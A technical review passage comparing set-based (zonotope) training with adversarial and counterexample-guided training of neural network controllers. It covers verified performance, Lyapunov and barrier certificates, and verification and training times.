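Unlike the F-radius that Koller and colleagues use for classifiers, the logarithm of the width puts more pressure on the set to shrink as the set gets smaller. For the earlier output with generators (0, 0.125, 0.125), the derivative with respect to each nonzero generator is 4 for the log-width and 0.71 for the F-radius. If the set were ten times smaller, the derivative would be 40 for the log-width and still 0.71 for the F-radius. The log-width penalty also has no minimum, and only the return favors an actor whose output still depends on its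 input.

Training encloses the controller's actions for one step at a time and never propagates a set through the system's dynamics. Only the verifier, which checks the finished controller, accounts for feedback over time.

### A proved lower bound on the return

Wendl and colleagues measure robustness by verified performance, a lower bound on the return under any allowed perturbations. They compute it with reachability analysis, which encloses all the states that the system can reach at each step. Their rewards penalise the weighted distance from a target state s*, so the bound is

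−Σₜ γᵗ · max over s in Sₜ of wᵀ|s − s*|

where Sₜ is the enclosure at step t and w contains the weights. The bound is pessimistic for two reasons. The enclosures contain impossible states, and the worst states at different steps may belong to different trajectories. An attack, by contrast, gives an upper limit on the worst-case return.

The formula that Wendl and colleagues print for the maximum can give too low a value. It adds half the width of the weighted sum wᵀs to the weighted distance at the centre of Sₜ, but movements in opposite directions cancel in that sum even though both can increase the distance. For example, if the reachable positions lie on the line from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) and the target is the origin, x + y is always 0, so the formula gives 0, although |x| + |y| can be 2. Adding the weighted half-width of each coordinate separately would give a valid bound. The difference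 is small where one coordinate has almost all the weight, but it could matter in the navigation task, which weights two coordinates equally.

### Results on four small tasks

The main experiments used four simulated tasks. A drone had to reach a given height (1D quadrotor) or hover in a vertical plane (2D quadrotor), a motor had to balance an inverted pendulum, and a vehicle had to drive around an obstacle to a target. The actor and the critic each had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons. Wendl and colleagues trained with ε = 0.1 and five random seeds.

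They compared their method with ordinary DDPG and several adversarial methods. Naive samples random perturbations and trains on the worst, Grad uses gradients to find a harmful perturbation, and MAD searches for the perturbation that changes the action most. The set-based agents could be verified at perturbation radii up to 9 times larger than the other agents could. On the 1D quadrotor, the SA-PC agent could still be verified at ε = 0.15, above the training radius.

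The set-based agents were also faster to verify. The table gives the verification time in seconds for the navigation task in four tools. A dash means the tool could not verify the agent.

| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 423.45 | 130.12 | – | – |
| Set-based | 1.99 | 20.65 | 4.49 | 1,903.24 |

Verification was 213 times faster in CORA, the toolbox in which Wendl and colleagues built their method, and six times faster in CROWN-Reach. The benefit therefore isn't limited to one tool. The table doesn't include agents trained on attacks, so it can't show whether they are as hard to verify as ordinary agents.

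The next table gives training times as multiples of the time for ordinary training. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ran on a different computer.

| Task | Naive | Grad | MAD | SA-PC | SA-SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | 1.3× | 1.3× | – | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| Pendulum | 1.1× | 1.1× | – | 1.6× | 4.2× |
| Navigation | 1.2× | 1.2× | – | 1.9× | 5.3× |
| Hopper | 1.3× | 1.6× | 3.0× | 7.7× | – |

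SA-SC is the slowest on the small tasks because it propagates sets through both networks. It also needs much more memory because it stores action sets with all their generators. SA-PC takes less than twice as long as ordinary training on the small tasks but almost eight times as long on Hopper. Wendl and colleagues call the increase "moderate", which fits only the small tasks.

Robustness also makes the controllers more cautious. SA-PC had the highest verified performance at large radii but could do worse than ordinary training at small ones, and its 1D quadrotor took longer to reach the target height. The simple controller above shows why, since lowering k from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the actions vary less with the measurement but moves the position only 10% closer to zero at each step, and the final error is no smaller. Values of ω between 0 and 1 recovered much of the lost performance at small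 radii.

### Weak controllers or loose bounds?

Agents trained with Naive and Grad did better than ordinary agents under the Naive and Grad attacks. But neither these methods nor MAD improved verified performance over ordinary training. Wendl and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps only against the attack used in training.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Low verified performance can mean that some perturbation defeats the controller, or only that the enclosure is too loose to rule this out. Looseness can have a very large effect, as it did for De Palma's PGD-trained image classifier. An attack that defeated the attack-trained agents but not the set-based ones would be convincing evidence. The Hopper results come closest, because SA-PC did better than the adversarial baselines under both random noise and the MAD attack. But its worst returns were also higher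 without noise, so part of its lead may reflect a better controller overall.

Other studies show that a tight verifier can prove a lot about controllers trained on attacks. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained a pendulum controller on states and disturbances that PGD found to violate a performance guarantee. They then measured the area of the region of starting angles and speeds for which the guarantee holds. The largest region in which PGD found no violation had an area of 13.1, and α,β-CROWN proved the guarantee for an area of 12.5, or 95% of that. Training took 6 minutes and verification took 26. In a harder test with an uncertain motor response, they took 19 and 96 minutes.

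Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, also trained controllers on PGD counterexamples and verified them with α,β-CROWN. They report that the regions from which their controllers bring the system to its target are 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of earlier methods. Neither study tested a set-based loss, so the results don't show which kind of training is better, but attack training can produce controllers that can be verified, at least for small systems and with a verifier that uses branch and bound.

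The best evidence on whether set-based training also makes a controller more robust in practice comes from a simulated robot arm that puts a bowl into a drawer. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* studies camera shifts of up to one degree and one millimetre along each axis. The image network stays fixed and reduces each picture to 32 numbers, and zonotopes pass only through the smaller network that turns these numbers into actions. The adversarial version uses PGD attacks within the same set. Both versions start from the same trained network and use the same data and training budget.

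The main measure is a limit, estimated from simulated runs, on how far a camera shift changes the arm's actions. It holds with 99% probability for new runs with random shifts from the same distribution. Over three seeds, the median limit was 0.111 for set-based training, 0.138 for PGD and 0.191 for training without a robustness term. One PGD-trained controller completed the task too rarely for a fair comparison. On the other two seeds, the limit for PGD was 1.22 and 1.48 times that for set-based training.

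The advantage would have looked far larger if measured by the enclosures. For the set-based controller, the enclosure was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change found by an attack. For the PGD-trained controller, it was more than 500 times as wide. So set-based training made the actions somewhat steadier and the bounds much tighter. A comparison based only on verified performance, like that of Wendl and colleagues, mixes the two effects. The evidence is also limited, since the comparison with PGD covers only one task. In a separate test on ten tasks, the set-based controllers reached the required success rate on only three, although the baseline without set-based training did so on only one.

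### Training on bounds or on counterexamples

Some control problems require a proof that the system always returns to a target state. A common proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a kind of energy that is zero only at the target. If the energy falls at every step, the system converges. The region of attraction is the set of starting states for which the proof holds. Counterexample-guided training is the control version of adversarial training. It uses PGD to search for states where the energy does not fall enough, and trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together on those states.

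Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, introduced a set-based alternative, CT-BaB. It computes an upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states and trains the networks to lower this bound. A single box around all the relevant states would give useless bounds, so CT-BaB repeatedly splits the boxes that it can't yet verify. For the 2D quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. The loss also includes a PGD term with a small weight, so it is a mixed loss like those used for classifiers.

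The table shows results for Yang and colleagues' counterexample training before each arrow and for CT-BaB after it. In the "partial" rows, the controller has to estimate the state from incomplete measurements.

| System | Training | Verification | Total | Volume of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 → 1.7 min | 33 → 1.8 s | 8.9 → 1.7 min | 239 → 505 |
| Pendulum, partial | 7.3 → 11.8 min | 94 → 5.3 s | 8.8 → 11.9 min | 6.3 → 12.2 |
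| Path tracking | 12.4 → 3.3 min | 39 → 3.0 s | 13.1 → 3.4 min | 18.3 → 20.8 |
| 2D quadrotor | 8.1 min → 1.5 h | 1.1 h → 49 s | 1.24 → 1.51 h | 3.3 → 54.4 |
| 2D quadrotor, partial | 7.5 min → 2.0 h | 8.9 → 0.8 h | 9.0 → 2.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB had the larger region and the faster verification on all five systems, but counterexample training took less total time on two of them. The gains in volume look large partly because the systems have several dimensions. In the last row, the region is 164 times larger, but in eight dimensions that is equivalent to being about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

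Much of the speed of verification comes from starting with the boxes from training. Without them, verification of the last system did not finish within 12 hours, although the region to verify was also much larger. The two methods also use different loss terms to enlarge the region, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training on bounds. The table is still evidence for set-based training, and this evidence doesn't depend on a loose verifier, because α,β-CROWN with branch and bound verified the controllers of both methods.

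Set-based training can prove a system safe without separate verification if the network being trained is a barrier certificate. A barrier certificate is a function that is positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero, so no trajectory from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* encloses the network's values in zonotopes and uses the sum of all possible violations of these three conditions as the loss. The system is proved safe when the loss reaches zero.

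This set-based method found a valid certificate in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training on counterexamples and verification, failed in some runs on three of them. On an eight-dimensional system, set-based training took 1.0 second on average and FOSSIL took 47.7. FOSSIL was faster on four systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.0. The set-based results also depended on choosing a suitable network for each system, since some networks failed in every run. The method trains certificates for systems with fixed behaviour and does not train controllers.

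### Systems beyond the reach of verifiers

The proofs about controllers in these studies all concern low-dimensional systems with known equations of motion. If the equations are wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the real machine. Wendl and colleagues could not compute verified performance for Hopper because no existing tool can enclose the reachable states of such tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that runs them. The only evidence of robustness for Hopper is therefore the controllers' returns under noise and attacks.

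*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) avoids this obstacle by learning a model of the environment and propagating sets through the model during training. This gives lower bounds on the return for MuJoCo tasks, but these bounds apply to the real simulator only to the extent that the learned model matches it.
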